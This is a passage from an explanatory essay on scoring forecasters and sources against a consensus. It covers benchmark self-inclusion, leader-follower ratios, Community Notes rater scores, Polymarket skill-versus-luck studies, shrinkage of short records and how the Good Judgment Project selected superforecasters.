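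However, individual analysts didn't consistently produce one type of forecast. Of those covering three firms in a quarter, only 6.7% used a single type for all three. It may therefore be better to give extra weight to an unusual forecast than to the analyst who made it.

### Leaving the source out of its own benchmark

In the Olympics example, C scores zero on the second day, when C's 25% happens to be the median. Against the median of the other two forecasters, which is 50%, C loses 0.69. Including C in the benchmark hides a poor forecast. It also makes good ones look less impressive: B's score would rise from 1.28 to 1.64 without B's own 90% in the median. (In its FAQ, Metaculus defines the Relative score using the median of all *other* forecasts.)

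Including a source in its own benchmark also gives it a reason to lie. Suppose the benchmark is the plain average of the source and one other forecaster, who says 20%, and the source believes the chance is 60%. If the source reports 60%, the benchmark is 40% and its expected score is 0.08. If it reports 44%, the benchmark is 32% and its expected score is 0.11. The source scores better by moving towards the other forecaster because an honest report would also improve the benchmark it is scored against. If the source makes up a tenth of the benchmark, its best report is about 55%. The effect is negligible in a crowd of hundreds, but many expert panels have ten members or fewer.

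Numerai's method has the same problem when one model has a large stake. Suppose a model and the combination of all the others are uncorrelated, and each has a covariance of 0.020 with the outcome. Measured against the others, the model's contribution is the full 0.020. If it holds half the total stake and is included in the Meta Model, its contribution is zero, because subtracting the Meta Model leaves half of the model's own signal minus half of the others', and their covariances with the outcome cancel. With a tenth of the stake, it loses about 12% of its contribution.

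Numerai originally dealt with this by building the benchmark from random subsets of users, so that very large stakers wouldn't suffer. Numerai's *Definitions* for the cryptocurrency tournament instead include the model being scored in the benchmark, weighted by its stake. This conveniently gives everyone the same benchmark, but it undervalues the models with the largest stakes.

Leaving the source out of the consensus doesn't help if others have already copied it. When a respected source moves from 20% to 60%, the consensus may rise from 20% to 50% by the evening. If the compiler uses the evening consensus, the source gets 0.18 for a correct forecast instead of the 1.10 it deserved, and might have done better to keep quiet. The compiler should use the consensus from just before the source published. Some prediction markets use market scoring rules, which similarly score each trader against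 the price just before they traded.

### Who moves first

All the scores described so far require a known outcome. Measures of whether a source leads the consensus require only dates and a record of what other people did next, so they can be calculated much sooner.

The best-known measure for stock analysts is Cooper and colleagues' leader-follower ratio. It is based on the idea that a forecast containing news should come after a quiet period and set off a burst of new forecasts. For each of an analyst's forecasts, the researcher takes a fixed number of other analysts' forecasts issued before it and the same number issued after it, then counts the days between each of them and the analyst's forecast. The ratio is the total number of days for the earlier forecasts divided by the total for the later ones. A ratio above 1 suggests that the analyst is a leader.

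*Leaders and Followers among Security Analysts* (Wang, 2006) gives an example with five forecasts before an analyst's own and five after. The earlier ones came 12, 10, 8, 7 and 5 days before, a total of 42. The later ones came 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 days after, a total of 20. The ratio is 42/20 = 2.1. (Wang prints 2.6, having added the first five to 52.) In a second example, rivals had published 1 to 5 days earlier and took 3 to 11 days to publish again, so the ratio is 15/35, or 0.43, and that analyst looks like a follower.

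One forecast isn't enough to judge an analyst. If forecasts arrived at random and at a steady rate, a ratio based on five forecasts on each side would exceed 2.3 about one time in ten. Wang therefore included only analysts with at least five forecasts. Wang also dropped any forecast made within five days of an earnings announcement, when everybody revises at once. Other news can still distort the measure, because an analyst will look like a leader only because they react fastest to a press release.

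Cooper and colleagues found that ranking analysts by timing was more informative than ranking them by accuracy or by the trading volume around their forecasts. Wang used the ratio on analysts who covered US technology companies between 1994 and 2003, and also found that leaders had more effect on prices. The leaders' forecasts were further from the consensus, too. Six months before the end of the company's financial year, they were slightly less accurate than followers' forecasts, scoring 0.486 against 0.512 on a scale from 0 for the least accurate analyst to 1 for the most accurate. Three months before the end, there was no clear difference.

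Leaders don't necessarily know less than followers, who can read the leader's forecast before writing their own. *Analysts' Dynamic Decisions* cites a theoretical result that, other things being equal, analysts with more precise private information tend to forecast earlier, so being first may signal better information. But the paper also points out that brokers value analysts partly for the trading they generate, and early forecasts generate more of it, so less informed analysts also have a reason to hurry.

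Leaders can also create the opinion they seem to predict. *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?* tries to separate influence from the effect of shared news. It estimates that analysts raise their forecasts by 0.21 to 0.36 cents for each cent by which another analyst's new forecast exceeds their own. In the earlier example, Ann forecast earnings of $1.20 a share when other analysts expected $1.00. By these estimates, her forecast alone would lead a typical rival to raise their forecast by 4 to 7 cents, even though the firm went on to earn $0.95. Analysts with better reputations have more influence, so a reputation for leading can sustain itself.

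Market reactions have a similar weakness. Loh and Stulz (2010), in *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?*, studied changes to analysts' recommendations on days without other news about the company. Only about 12% visibly moved the share price in the expected direction, and those changes were more likely to come from analysts who had previously been ahead of other analysts.

Their best example is Meredith Whitney, who downgraded the bank Citigroup on November 1, 2007. Its shares fell 6.9%, and its chief executive resigned two days later. But other analysts had published similar reports downgrading Citigroup in the preceding weeks. A compiler who goes by share prices would count Whitney as first, while one who goes by dates would credit the earlier analysts, whom hardly anyone remembers.

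### Rating notes before the result is known

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, scores its volunteers partly on whether they anticipate a group decision. Volunteers write notes on posts that may be misleading, and others rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. As of June 2026, X said it shows a note publicly if enough people from different points of view find it helpful.

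In Community Notes, a volunteer's rating counts toward their own score only if they made it before they could have known the result. The program's *Contributor helpfulness scores*, as of September 2024, calls these ratings "valid." They have to come within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X publishes all the ratings after that, and before the note first gets a status of Helpful or Not Helpful. If the note later switches from one status to the other, ratings made before the latest switch count. Notes that never reach either status don't affect the score. For notes written before May 18, 2022, only the first five ratings were valid.

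The rater's score is:

(*s* − 10*h*) / *t*

Here *t* is the number of valid ratings, *s* is how many of them matched the note's final status, and *h* is the number of notes the person rated helpful that others overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. Someone with 24 matches in 30 valid ratings scores 0.80. If they had also rated one abusive note helpful, they would score (24 − 10)/30, or 0.47.

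Under those rules, X calculates every note's status once, removes the ratings of anyone who scores below 0.66, and calculates it again. Raters also need at least ten ratings, including at least one valid one, and if they write notes, those have to be good enough. *Community Notes by X*, an outside reader's explanation of the algorithm, calls this filtering the weirdest part because it drops people for being bad at predicting what the group will decide.

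Twitter (now X) applied the same idea to newcomers. According to the company, from 2022 newcomers started with a "Rating Impact" of zero and had to reach five before they could write notes. They earned points by rating notes that later received a status, and Social Media Today reported that rating a note before it had a status would raise the score.

The timing rule stops people from getting a perfect record by looking up old notes and agreeing with the result, but it doesn't single out people who see what others miss. If 80% of the notes that got a status turned out to be Helpful, someone who rated every note helpful would score 0.80 and pass comfortably, unless they endorsed something abusive. Subtracting that score from each rater's score would fix this, much as the relative score subtracts the consensus.

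The final status is also only an opinion. If a note is true but most people on one side of politics reject it, it may never be rated Helpful, and those who recognized it as true get no credit. If it ends up Not Helpful, they lose credit. Requiring agreement across different viewpoints should make such mistakes rarer, but *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) finds weaknesses in the system.

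### When leading means being right

The difference between predicting the truth and predicting opinion is easy to see if the compiler uses a later consensus in place of the outcome. Suppose a source says 60% when the consensus is 20%, and the consensus later rises to 70%. The compiler could give the source 70% of the score it would get if the event happened and 30% of the score it would get if it didn't:

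0.7 × 1.10 + 0.3 × (−0.69) = 0.56

Scoring a source against the later consensus lets us evaluate it before the outcome is known. But the source then scores best by predicting the consensus, even when it disagrees. If it thinks an event has a 30% chance but expects the consensus to be 80% by the spring, it should report 80% to maximize its score.

The two goals coincide if the later consensus reflects everything the source knew, correctly weighed, because the source's best guess of where the consensus will end up is then the same as its honest probability. The consensus on stomach ulcers corrected itself after about ten years, so a compiler who gave Barry Marshall credit when specialists accepted his view would have been right.

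The consensus doesn't always correct itself. *Security Analyst Independence* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2004) retells an example from the economist Abhijit Banerjee. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip, and 99 of the 100 tips favor B. The person whose tip favors A happens to choose first, and goes to A.

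The second person sees this and works out that the first tip favored A, which cancels out their own. That leaves the original 51% in favor of A, so they also choose A. Their choice reveals nothing about their tip, so the third person is in the same position as the second, and so is everyone after that. All 100 people eat at A, though nearly all the evidence favored B.

The first diner has a perfect record on any measure of leading, because they held the view before anyone else and everybody adopted it. The later consensus would not reveal the mistake, because nobody ever went to B.

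Mistakes like this are easier to catch when something outside the group settles the question. Companies announce their earnings every few months, so an analyst who leads others the wrong way will soon have the errors on record. At the Monte Verde archaeological site in Chile, almost three decades passed before independent investigators disputed the date the profession had accepted. Measures of how often a source leads the consensus are most tempting on questions like that, where the compiler would otherwise wait years for an answer. It's reasonable to use them there as a provisional score, with a note of what evidence could overturn it.

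### Paying for earliness

A source that was right in January is often more useful than one that was right in March, even if both were ahead of the consensus. One way to reflect this is to score a forecast for every day it stands and average over the days the question is open, as Metaculus does. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and the consensus is at 20% for the first 30 days, then jumps to 60%. If the event happens, a source that says 60% from the start scores 1.10 a day for 30 days, which averages 0.33, while a source that says 60% from day 21 averages 0.11. If the event doesn't happen, they average -0.21 and -0.07.

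The compiler has to decide in advance how much each day counts. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening at the end of January and cannot happen later, but the question stays open through December if it doesn't happen. If the compiler averages scores over only the months the question was open, the January forecast makes up the whole score when the event happens and one-twelfth of it when it doesn't. A source that believes the chance is 50% would then get its best expected score by forecasting 92% in January. Metaculus avoids this by scoring each day after an early result as zero.

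Giving early days extra weight is fine as long as everyone knows the weights beforehand. Some Metaculus tournaments have done something similar by basing the participation part of the prize formula on the period when the median was hidden.

Daily averages suit forecasters who update their forecasts regularly, but are unfair to a columnist who makes a forecast once, because it is still scored every day as the news changes. Metaculus has considered ranking people on the forecast they had when the median was first revealed, or when 10% of the question's lifetime had passed. For published claims, the simplest equivalent is to score the claim once, against the consensus on the day it appeared.

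Neither approach rewards a source much for being a day or two ahead, which can matter enormously in an emergency. A forecaster who was slow to recognize the danger of COVID-19 later proposed large rewards for early, correct moves away from the consensus, especially on very rare events. Keeping up with every possible disaster takes a lot of work, and most of it comes to nothing, so few people will do it for an ordinary score. But faster information about the pandemic would have been worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and a tiny fraction of that would have paid for the work.

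The proposal is a sound way to get people to look, but if it rewards correct warnings without penalizing false alarms, the best strategy is to warn about everything. The compiler can avoid this by multiplying the whole relative score, including losses, by a number chosen in advance. A pandemic question, for example, might count a hundred times as much as one about a local election. Honest reporting is still the best strategy, because multiplying every possible score by the same number doesn't change which report scores highest.

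The logarithmic score already favors people who warn of rare events. If the consensus gives a disaster a 1% chance and a source gives it 10%, the source gains 2.30 if the disaster happens and loses only 0.10 if it doesn't. The source can therefore raise 24 false alarms for every correct one and roughly break even. Under the Brier rule, it would gain 0.17 or lose 0.01, so it would break even at about 17 false alarms for every correct one.

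A forecasting tournament can't reward a warning about a new virus until it has a question on new viruses, and by then the earliest warnings have already appeared elsewhere. Someone compiling a record from dated posts and articles can count from the day of publication, which is better for finding people who were early. But the compiler writes the question already knowing that there was a pandemic, and so has to look just as hard for everyone who warned of outbreaks that never became pandemics.

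## Telling skill from luck

Suppose a compiler follows 1,000 sources with no special insight. Each makes ten contrarian calls, and each call has a 20% chance of coming true. The average source gets two right, but about 33 sources get five or more. Now add 20 skilled sources whose calls come true 40% of the time. About seven of them also get five or more. If the compiler shortlists every source with at least five correct calls, the list will have about 40 sources, and fewer than one in five will be skilled.

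Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if luck alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. An unskilled source has a 3.3% chance of getting five or more right, so everyone on the shortlist passes that test. Most of them are still lucky rather than skilled, because the compiler started with 50 unskilled sources for every skilled one.

A higher bar doesn't help much. If the compiler requires seven correct calls out of ten, about two sources pass. One of them is skilled, and the other 19 skilled sources miss out. Collecting more calls works better. With 50 calls each and a bar of 18 correct, about 15 skilled sources pass and only about six unskilled ones do. The compiler could also wait for the 40 sources on the original shortlist to make ten more calls each. About four would get five or more right again, and around 70% of those would be skilled.

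These figures apply only if each call is a separate test. Michael Burry's profits in 2008 came from bets that all depended on the US housing market, so they are little better evidence of skill than a single bet would be. A pundit's ten predictions are also closer to one call than ten if they all follow from one theory about inflation.

### Why a famous hit can be a bad sign

In that example, the compiler knew about every call, but people who admire a famous prediction usually don't know how many others the same person made. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that in such cases an accurate forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment.

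Extreme events are rare and the early evidence for them is usually weak, so a forecaster who weighs that evidence properly will seldom predict one. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, people who overreact to signals make extreme forecasts more often, so they also catch more of the extreme events that do happen.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose companies' sales growth varies around the industry average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Analysts see early evidence that equals the true figure plus an error, which also has a standard deviation of 10 points. Half the variance in the evidence is noise, so the best forecast is half as far from the industry average as the evidence suggests. Careful analysts make this adjustment, while hasty ones take the evidence at face value.

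One company then beats its industry by 25 points. A hasty analyst had a 69% chance of forecasting a lead of 20 points or more. A careful analyst would have forecast that only if the evidence pointed to a lead of 40 or more, which had a 7% chance of happening. If half of all analysts are hasty, they make up about nine in ten of those who forecast a lead of 20 or more. Yet across all companies, hasty analysts are typically off by 10 points, compared with 7 for careful ones. Hasty analysts would be just as accurate if they ignored the evidence and forecast the industry average for every company.

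Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. Denrell (2013) writes in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the people in the experiments whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst predictors, though others remembered them for their successes. Warwick Business School, where he taught, reported that the wild predictions came from participants who tolerated more risk and were more willing to stand apart from others.

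The newspaper data covered three years of forecasts for interest rates and inflation. A forecaster scored a success when both the outcome and their own forecast were more than 20% above or below the average forecast. The forecaster with the most successes, six, had the worst overall accuracy, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for everyone else.

Denrell's other example is the economist Sung Won Sohn, who made the most accurate forecast in the last period by predicting high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn reportedly got the idea from visiting a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

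A critic on the investment site Daily Speculations objected that the study covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005, a period long past by the time the *Harvard Business Review* wrote about it, and wondered whether the researchers had chosen the dates to suit their result. The short period is a weakness because all the forecasters faced the same few surprises, so someone with one mistaken theory of the economy could look bad throughout. The 20% threshold is also odd for this period, because the Federal Reserve held its main interest rate at 1% from June 2003 to June 2004, and when rates are that low, an ordinary quarter-point change counts as extreme.

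The post also dismissed the study's main statistic, a correlation of 0.53 between a forecaster's share of extreme successes and their average error. It argued that people who often stray far from the average forecast are bound to have larger errors. That's largely true, but it's also Denrell and Fang's point. Such forecasters will collect both hits and errors, so a reader who sees only the hits will be misled. The correlation doesn't show that a source's hits are worthless once the misses are counted too.

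Denrell goes further, saying that bold successes don't signal competence at all and that even two of them are more likely to be a fluke. In the opening example, a source whose first two contrarian calls both come true has only a 7% chance of being skilled, so he's right that it's probably a fluke. But the chance was 2% before those calls, so the hits are some evidence of skill when the compiler has the complete list.

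### Skill and luck on Polymarket

Prediction markets provide much longer records than newspaper surveys. Their contracts pay out if an event happens, so traders can read the price as a probability. Every trade has a date and a price that shows the consensus at that moment, so the compiler doesn't have to guess what a columnist meant.

*Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, is a large study of individual traders. It covers Polymarket, where people bet on politics, sports, cryptocurrency prices and many other things. According to The Jerusalem Post, the data include 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading on 98,906 events between 2023 and 2025.

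The researchers wanted to know whether each account's profit could be luck. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes their test:

1. Take all of an account's trades and keep the event, contract, size, price and time of each one.
2. For each event, pick a direction at random, so that some purchases become sales and some sales become purchases. Do this event by event and not trade by trade, because 50 trades on one election aren't 50 separate decisions.
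3. Calculate the profit, and repeat the process 10,000 times.
4. Class the account as a skilled winner if fewer than 5% of the random versions did as well as the real one.

For example, suppose a trader buys one contract at 20 cents in each of ten events, and five pay out a dollar. The trader gains 80 cents five times and loses 20 cents five times, for a profit of $3. Of the 1,024 ways to assign directions to the ten trades, 62 (6%) earn at least $3. The trader therefore narrowly fails the test, even with the record that earned a place on the opening shortlist.

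The test sorts accounts into these classes:

| Class | Share of accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Skilled winners: made more than luck would explain | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners: made money, but luck could explain it | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers: lost money, but luck could explain it | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers: lost more than luck would explain | 6.4% |
| Market makers: profit by offering to buy and sell | 0.1% |

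Skilled winners and market makers together took just over 30% of all gains, and lucky winners took nearly all the rest. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts were skilled, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*. Total profit is a poor measure of skill because it depends heavily on bet size. Someone who bets a million dollars on an election at even odds and wins will rank near the top by profit, but half of the randomized versions of that account would do just as well.

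The 3.14% figure doesn't prove that anyone is skilled, because a 5% threshold can let through up to about 5% of traders with no skill. A second test provides better evidence. The researchers classified accounts using some of the events, then tested them on the events they had held back. Of the accounts that looked skilled on the first set, 44% also looked skilled on the second. Nechepurenko compares this with about 10% in published studies of mutual fund managers.

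If unskilled accounts pass the second test 5% of the time and skilled ones always pass, then about 41% of the accounts that passed the first test must have been skilled for 44% of them to pass the second. If skilled accounts sometimes fail, the share must be higher. So a large part of this group probably does have some skill. But Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, goes a little far in writing that about 3% of accounts earn profits persistently, because more than half of the accounts that passed the first test failed the second.

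The researchers also chose the held-back events at random, not from a later period. If a trader believed throughout 2024 that polls understated support for Donald Trump, and was lucky to be right, that one belief could have paid off in several events. A random split would put some of those events in each set. The 44% therefore doesn't measure how many of this year's skilled traders will still be skilled next year.

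*Whether Is Not When* (2026) looked at groups of Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines, which it calls ladders. It separated the profit traders made on *when* an event happened from the profit they made on *whether* it did. Among 13,241 accounts with timing profits in at least five ladders, 7.8% had a significant record. After allowing for luck, the paper estimates that only 1.4% to 3.8% were skilled at timing. The paper also split the ladders by time. Of the accounts that did well in the earlier half, 22.5% had a significant record in the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. Early success therefore predicted later success, but most accounts that did well early didn't repeat it.

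Akey, Grégoire and colleagues are more doubtful. In 588 million Polymarket trades, they found that traders' results persisted only modestly from month to month, and they say this persistence may reflect sample selection rather than skill. For example, if losing traders quit, the remaining accounts will look more consistent than traders in general are. They also found that successful traders tend to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders accept existing offers. Some of what the randomization test measures as skill may therefore be patience about prices, which wouldn't help anyone predict events.

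Studies that rank traders by accuracy differ on whether more accurate traders earn more. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes a paper by Joshua Della Vedova in which more accurate traders weren't more profitable, mostly because they bought after the price already reflected the news. Hsiang-Chieh Yang, whose abstract appears in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026), found that the 5% of traders with the best past accuracy went on to earn $121 per market when others accepted their offers and $63 when they accepted other people's offers.

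A trader who buys only at 95 cents will be right about 19 times in 20 without knowing anything the market doesn't, which explains Della Vedova's finding. Scott Alexander makes the same objection to rewarding agreement with experts. The solution here, as there, is to compare the trader with the price at the time of the trade.

### Shrinking a short record

Instead of dividing sources into skilled and lucky, a compiler can estimate how good each one is by moving its record towards the average of comparable sources, with short records moving furthest. Statisticians call this shrinkage. For a source that got *h* calls right out of *n*, the formula is:

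estimated hit rate = (*h* + *k* × *m*) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *m* is the average hit rate of comparable sources. The formula adds *k* imaginary calls to the source's record, with a hit rate of *m*. If *k* is large, the source needs a long record before its estimated hit rate can move far from *m*.

The right value of *k* depends on how much sources really differ. If their true hit rates have a standard deviation of *d*, then:

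*k* = *m*(1 − *m*) / *d*² − 1

Suppose the average contrarian call has a 20% chance of coming true, and the sources' true hit rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Then *k* is 0.16/0.0064 − 1 = 24, which gives these estimates:

| Record | Raw hit rate | Estimated hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 right out of 1 | 100% | 23% |
| 5 right out of 10 | 50% | 29% |
| 20 right out of 40 | 50% | 39% |
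| 50 right out of 100 | 50% | 44% |

A perfect record of one call is worth less than a record of five out of ten, which seems right.

Nobody can observe true hit rates, but a compiler can use the records of many sources to estimate how much they vary. If every source made ten calls with a 20% chance each, luck alone would give their raw hit rates a standard deviation of about 12.6 points. If the observed standard deviation is a little under 15 points, the extra variation implies that true hit rates have a standard deviation of about 8 points. If it is no higher than 12.6, the records give no reason to treat any source differently.

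In the opening example, skilled sources are so rare that *k* is about 210. A source with five hits out of ten then has an estimated hit rate of 22%, barely above the average. The compiler can trust this estimate even for the best record out of a thousand, because the formula already allows for the number of lucky records expected in a field that size. But the compiler has to calculate *m* and *k* from the whole field, because calculating them from the shortlist would shrink every estimate towards an average that is mostly luck.

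The same method works for relative scores. If comparable sources average zero, the compiler multiplies a source's average score by *n*/(*n* + *k*). Here *k* is now the variance of scores on single questions divided by the variance of the sources' true averages. If the standard deviation is 0.8 for scores on single questions and 0.1 for true averages, *k* is 64, and an average of 0.20 over 25 questions shrinks to about 0.06.

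The smaller a source's advantage, the more questions a compiler needs to tell it from luck. The overconfident source described earlier says 60% when the consensus says 20%, for events that happen 45% of the time. Its advantage averages 0.11 per question, but each score is either 1.10 or −0.69. With scores that far apart, the compiler would need about 250 independent questions before the advantage was twice the standard error, which is the typical amount by which luck moves the average. If 60% of the events happened, as the source said, about 21 questions would be enough.

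Few columnists will make 250 checkable claims that differ so sharply from the consensus. For most of them, the compiler will have to rely heavily on the average of comparable sources, so the choice of comparison group matters. If a cardiologist and an anonymous account both disagree with most cardiologists, the cardiologist probably belongs with dissenting specialists and the account with other anonymous accounts. The compiler should choose the group before looking at the source's results, because it's easy to find a flattering group for a source you already trust.

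### Does accuracy carry over to other subjects?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's poll and Alexander's "general factor of correctness" both rest on the assumption that people who are right about one subject are more likely to be right about others. There is surprisingly little direct evidence on this.

Some of what makes a forecaster good probably carries over between topics. Denrell thinks people make unusual predictions because of their worldview, personality and tolerance for risk, along with what they happen to know. Someone who overreacts to weak evidence about inflation may do the same with evidence about a virus. The accuracy of superforecasters across many questions about world affairs suggests that careful habits help on more than one topic. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that prediction markets and polls were equally good at identifying the best forecasters, and that relying on a select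 group improved forecasts in both. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on one way of collecting forecasts, but this isn't evidence that skill carries over from politics to medicine.

Knowledge is harder to transfer. Denrell gives the example of a chief executive who has one big success and then gets an enormous salary to repeat it in another industry. He doubts that such people deserve the money, since the original success may have owed little to skill.

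Skill can fail to carry over even between two questions about the same event. *Whether Is Not When* found a small group of traders who were good at judging when things would happen, but almost none who were good at judging whether they would. A compiler would therefore have had no good reason to give the traders who were good at timing extra weight on whether a ceasefire would happen at all.

*Prediction Market Accuracy* leaves much of this unsettled because it classifies each account on all its trades together. Nechepurenko points out that sports made up 35% of trading volume, politics 36% and cryptocurrency 19%, and that skill probably means something different in each. A basketball bettor may be quick to read injury reports, while a cryptocurrency trader may be good at tracking large transfers. A few accounts may have had inside information. Nechepurenko wants separate results for each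 category. A more useful test for weighting sources would be to select the accounts that did best on sports and see how they did on politics. Polymarket's transaction history is public, so anyone with enough computing power could try it.

A test of whether accuracy carries over from one subject to another is likely to show a weak correlation even if it carries over well, because luck affects both records. If *k* is 24 and each source has made ten calls in each subject, only 10/34, or 29%, of the variation in raw hit rates reflects real differences between sources. A true correlation of 0.5 between the subjects would then show up as about 0.15. Someone who ran Alexander's survey of economists with only a handful of questions could easily conclude that there's no general factor when there is one. Dividing the correlation in the raw records by 0.29 corrects for this.

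To estimate a source's advantage in a new subject, a compiler multiplies the source's estimated advantage in the old subject by the estimated true correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.2, and contrarian calls in both subjects have the same average and spread as before. A source with 50 right out of 100 in economics has an estimated hit rate of 44%, which is 24 points above the 20% average. In medicine, its estimated advantage would be about 5 points, for a hit rate of about 25%. Barry Marshall's single success with ulcers would raise the estimate for his next contrarian claim about the stomach from 20% to 23%, and for a claim about heart disease to just under 21%.

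## Choosing whom to weight and how much

Suppose four sources give an event chances of 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%. A compiler who weights them equally gets 40%. One who averages only the second and fourth, because they have the best records, gets 50%. One who keeps all four but weights them 1, 3, 2 and 4 to match their records gets 47%. Which approach works best depends mostly on how much the sources differ in skill and whether there are enough resolved questions to measure those differences.

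### How the Good Judgment Project picked superforecasters

The best-known case for relying on a select few comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers launched in 2011. It was one of five university teams in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016) reports that by 2015, more than 25,000 people had made well over a million forecasts on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone.

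*Crowd Prediction Systems* describes how the project found its superforecasters:

1. Recruit people with at least a bachelor's degree, give them about two hours of tests and about an hour of training, and assign them at random to work alone, in teams or in a play-money prediction market.
2. Ask about 100 questions over nine months, and let people update their forecasts as often as they like.
3. Score each forecast every day with the Brier rule. If someone skips a question, give them the typical score of their peers, so that nobody can climb the table by answering only easy questions. In the market, rank people by earnings instead.
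4. At the end of the season, invite the top 2% of each group to be superforecasters in the next one.

In the fourth season, the project had enough superforecasters to put some in teams and others in their own market. It then compared each group's combined forecast with that of ordinary forecasters on 136 questions. The Brier scores in this comparison count the squared error on both outcomes, so the worst possible score is 2, not 1.

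| System | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 0.203 | 0.156 | 23% |
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 | 20% |

The superforecasters won even though each ordinary crowd was more than three times as large. Both groups were about equally well calibrated, and the superforecasters' whole advantage came from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

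*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) credited the project's success to training, teamwork and putting the best performers together. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. It improved Brier scores by 6–11%, according to *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016). The effect of teamwork is harder to isolate in the fourth-season figures. Teams beat markets by 6% among ordinary forecasters and 10% among superforecasters, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and market traders also learn from each other through the price.

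Selection seems to explain most of the superforecasters' margin. In the market, everybody traded alone and had taken the training, but superforecasters did 20% better. Of the 122 superforecasters, 100 had only just earned the title, so experience in elite teams can't account for much of the gap. But being named a superforecaster may have made them try harder. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and credits motivation and good teammates as well as ability. Members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share news and question each other, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

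Two years in a row, the first season's leaders did not fall back towards the average in the second, which they would have done if they had mostly been lucky. But they had also moved into better teams, which could have hidden some decline. Ordinary forecasters who stayed in the same system give a cleaner test. In polls, where people state probabilities directly, the correlation between their rankings in consecutive seasons was 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for another. In markets it was only 0.25 and 0.18, perhaps because one large bet can decide a trader's whole season.

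These correlations are much lower than the 0.74 researchers find when they split each forecaster's questions into two random halves. Some skill or effort evidently fades over a year, so the season-to-season figures are the better guide for choosing next year's sources.

### Spotting talent before there is a record

Few people who need forecasts can recruit thousands of volunteers and wait nine months. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) looked for quicker signs of skill among 515 Good Judgment forecasters who worked alone. If a sign depended on the forecasting questions, they measured it on half of each person's questions. They then compared each sign with accuracy on the other half. In this table, a positive correlation means that forecasters who scored higher on a sign tended to be more accurate.

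| Sign | Correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Staying close to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | about 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0 |

Past accuracy is the best guide, and even a fairly short record is useful. Each half contained about 21 questions, so a correlation of 0.74 corresponds to a *k* of about 8 in the shrinkage formula. This *k* is low because this crowd included some very poor forecasters. Telling apart a dozen good specialists would take a much longer record.

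Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence predicted accuracy in a later tournament, and that free intelligence tests did as well as paid ones. What people said about themselves was nearly useless. Tetlock's earlier research on political experts had popularized the distinction between "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big one. Among the Good Judgment forecasters, a questionnaire about this had no significant relationship with accuracy. Tetlock had also found that more famous experts were more overconfident, which is a reason to be wary of choosing pundits by their fame.

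Closeness to the crowd, the measure in the second row of the table, is awkward to use when looking for sources ahead of the consensus. It is a good sign because the crowd is usually about right and people who often stray far from it are usually wrong. But Barry Marshall would have scored badly on it in 1984, and Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that it may miss accurate people with unusual views. They predicted accuracy better when they combined it with confident first forecasts and frequent updates. The measure seems best suited to weeding out poor forecasters from a large group of strangers.

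Readers can easily observe how people update their forecasts outside tournaments. For example, they can check whether a columnist revised a forecast as news came in, or defended it for a year and then abandoned it.

Their review also gives some evidence on whether skill carries over between subjects. Among Tetlock's political experts, calibration inside a person's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. The correlation for the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones was 0.31. Luck lowers both figures, and all the questions were about politics and economics.

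### Weighting people by what they add

Selecting the top 2% discards what the other 98% know. A compiler can instead weight each person by how much they improve the combined forecast. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure this by comparing the crowd's performance with and without each person. Numerai once scored its models on the same principle.

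For each past question, the compiler calculates the Brier score of the crowd's average without a given person and subtracts the score with that person included. The average of these differences is the person's contribution. The compiler drops everyone whose contribution isn't positive and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 50% and 10%, and it happens. Their average is 40%, which has a Brier score of 0.36 on the scale from 0 to 1.

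| Person's forecast | Average without them | Brier score without them | Contribution |
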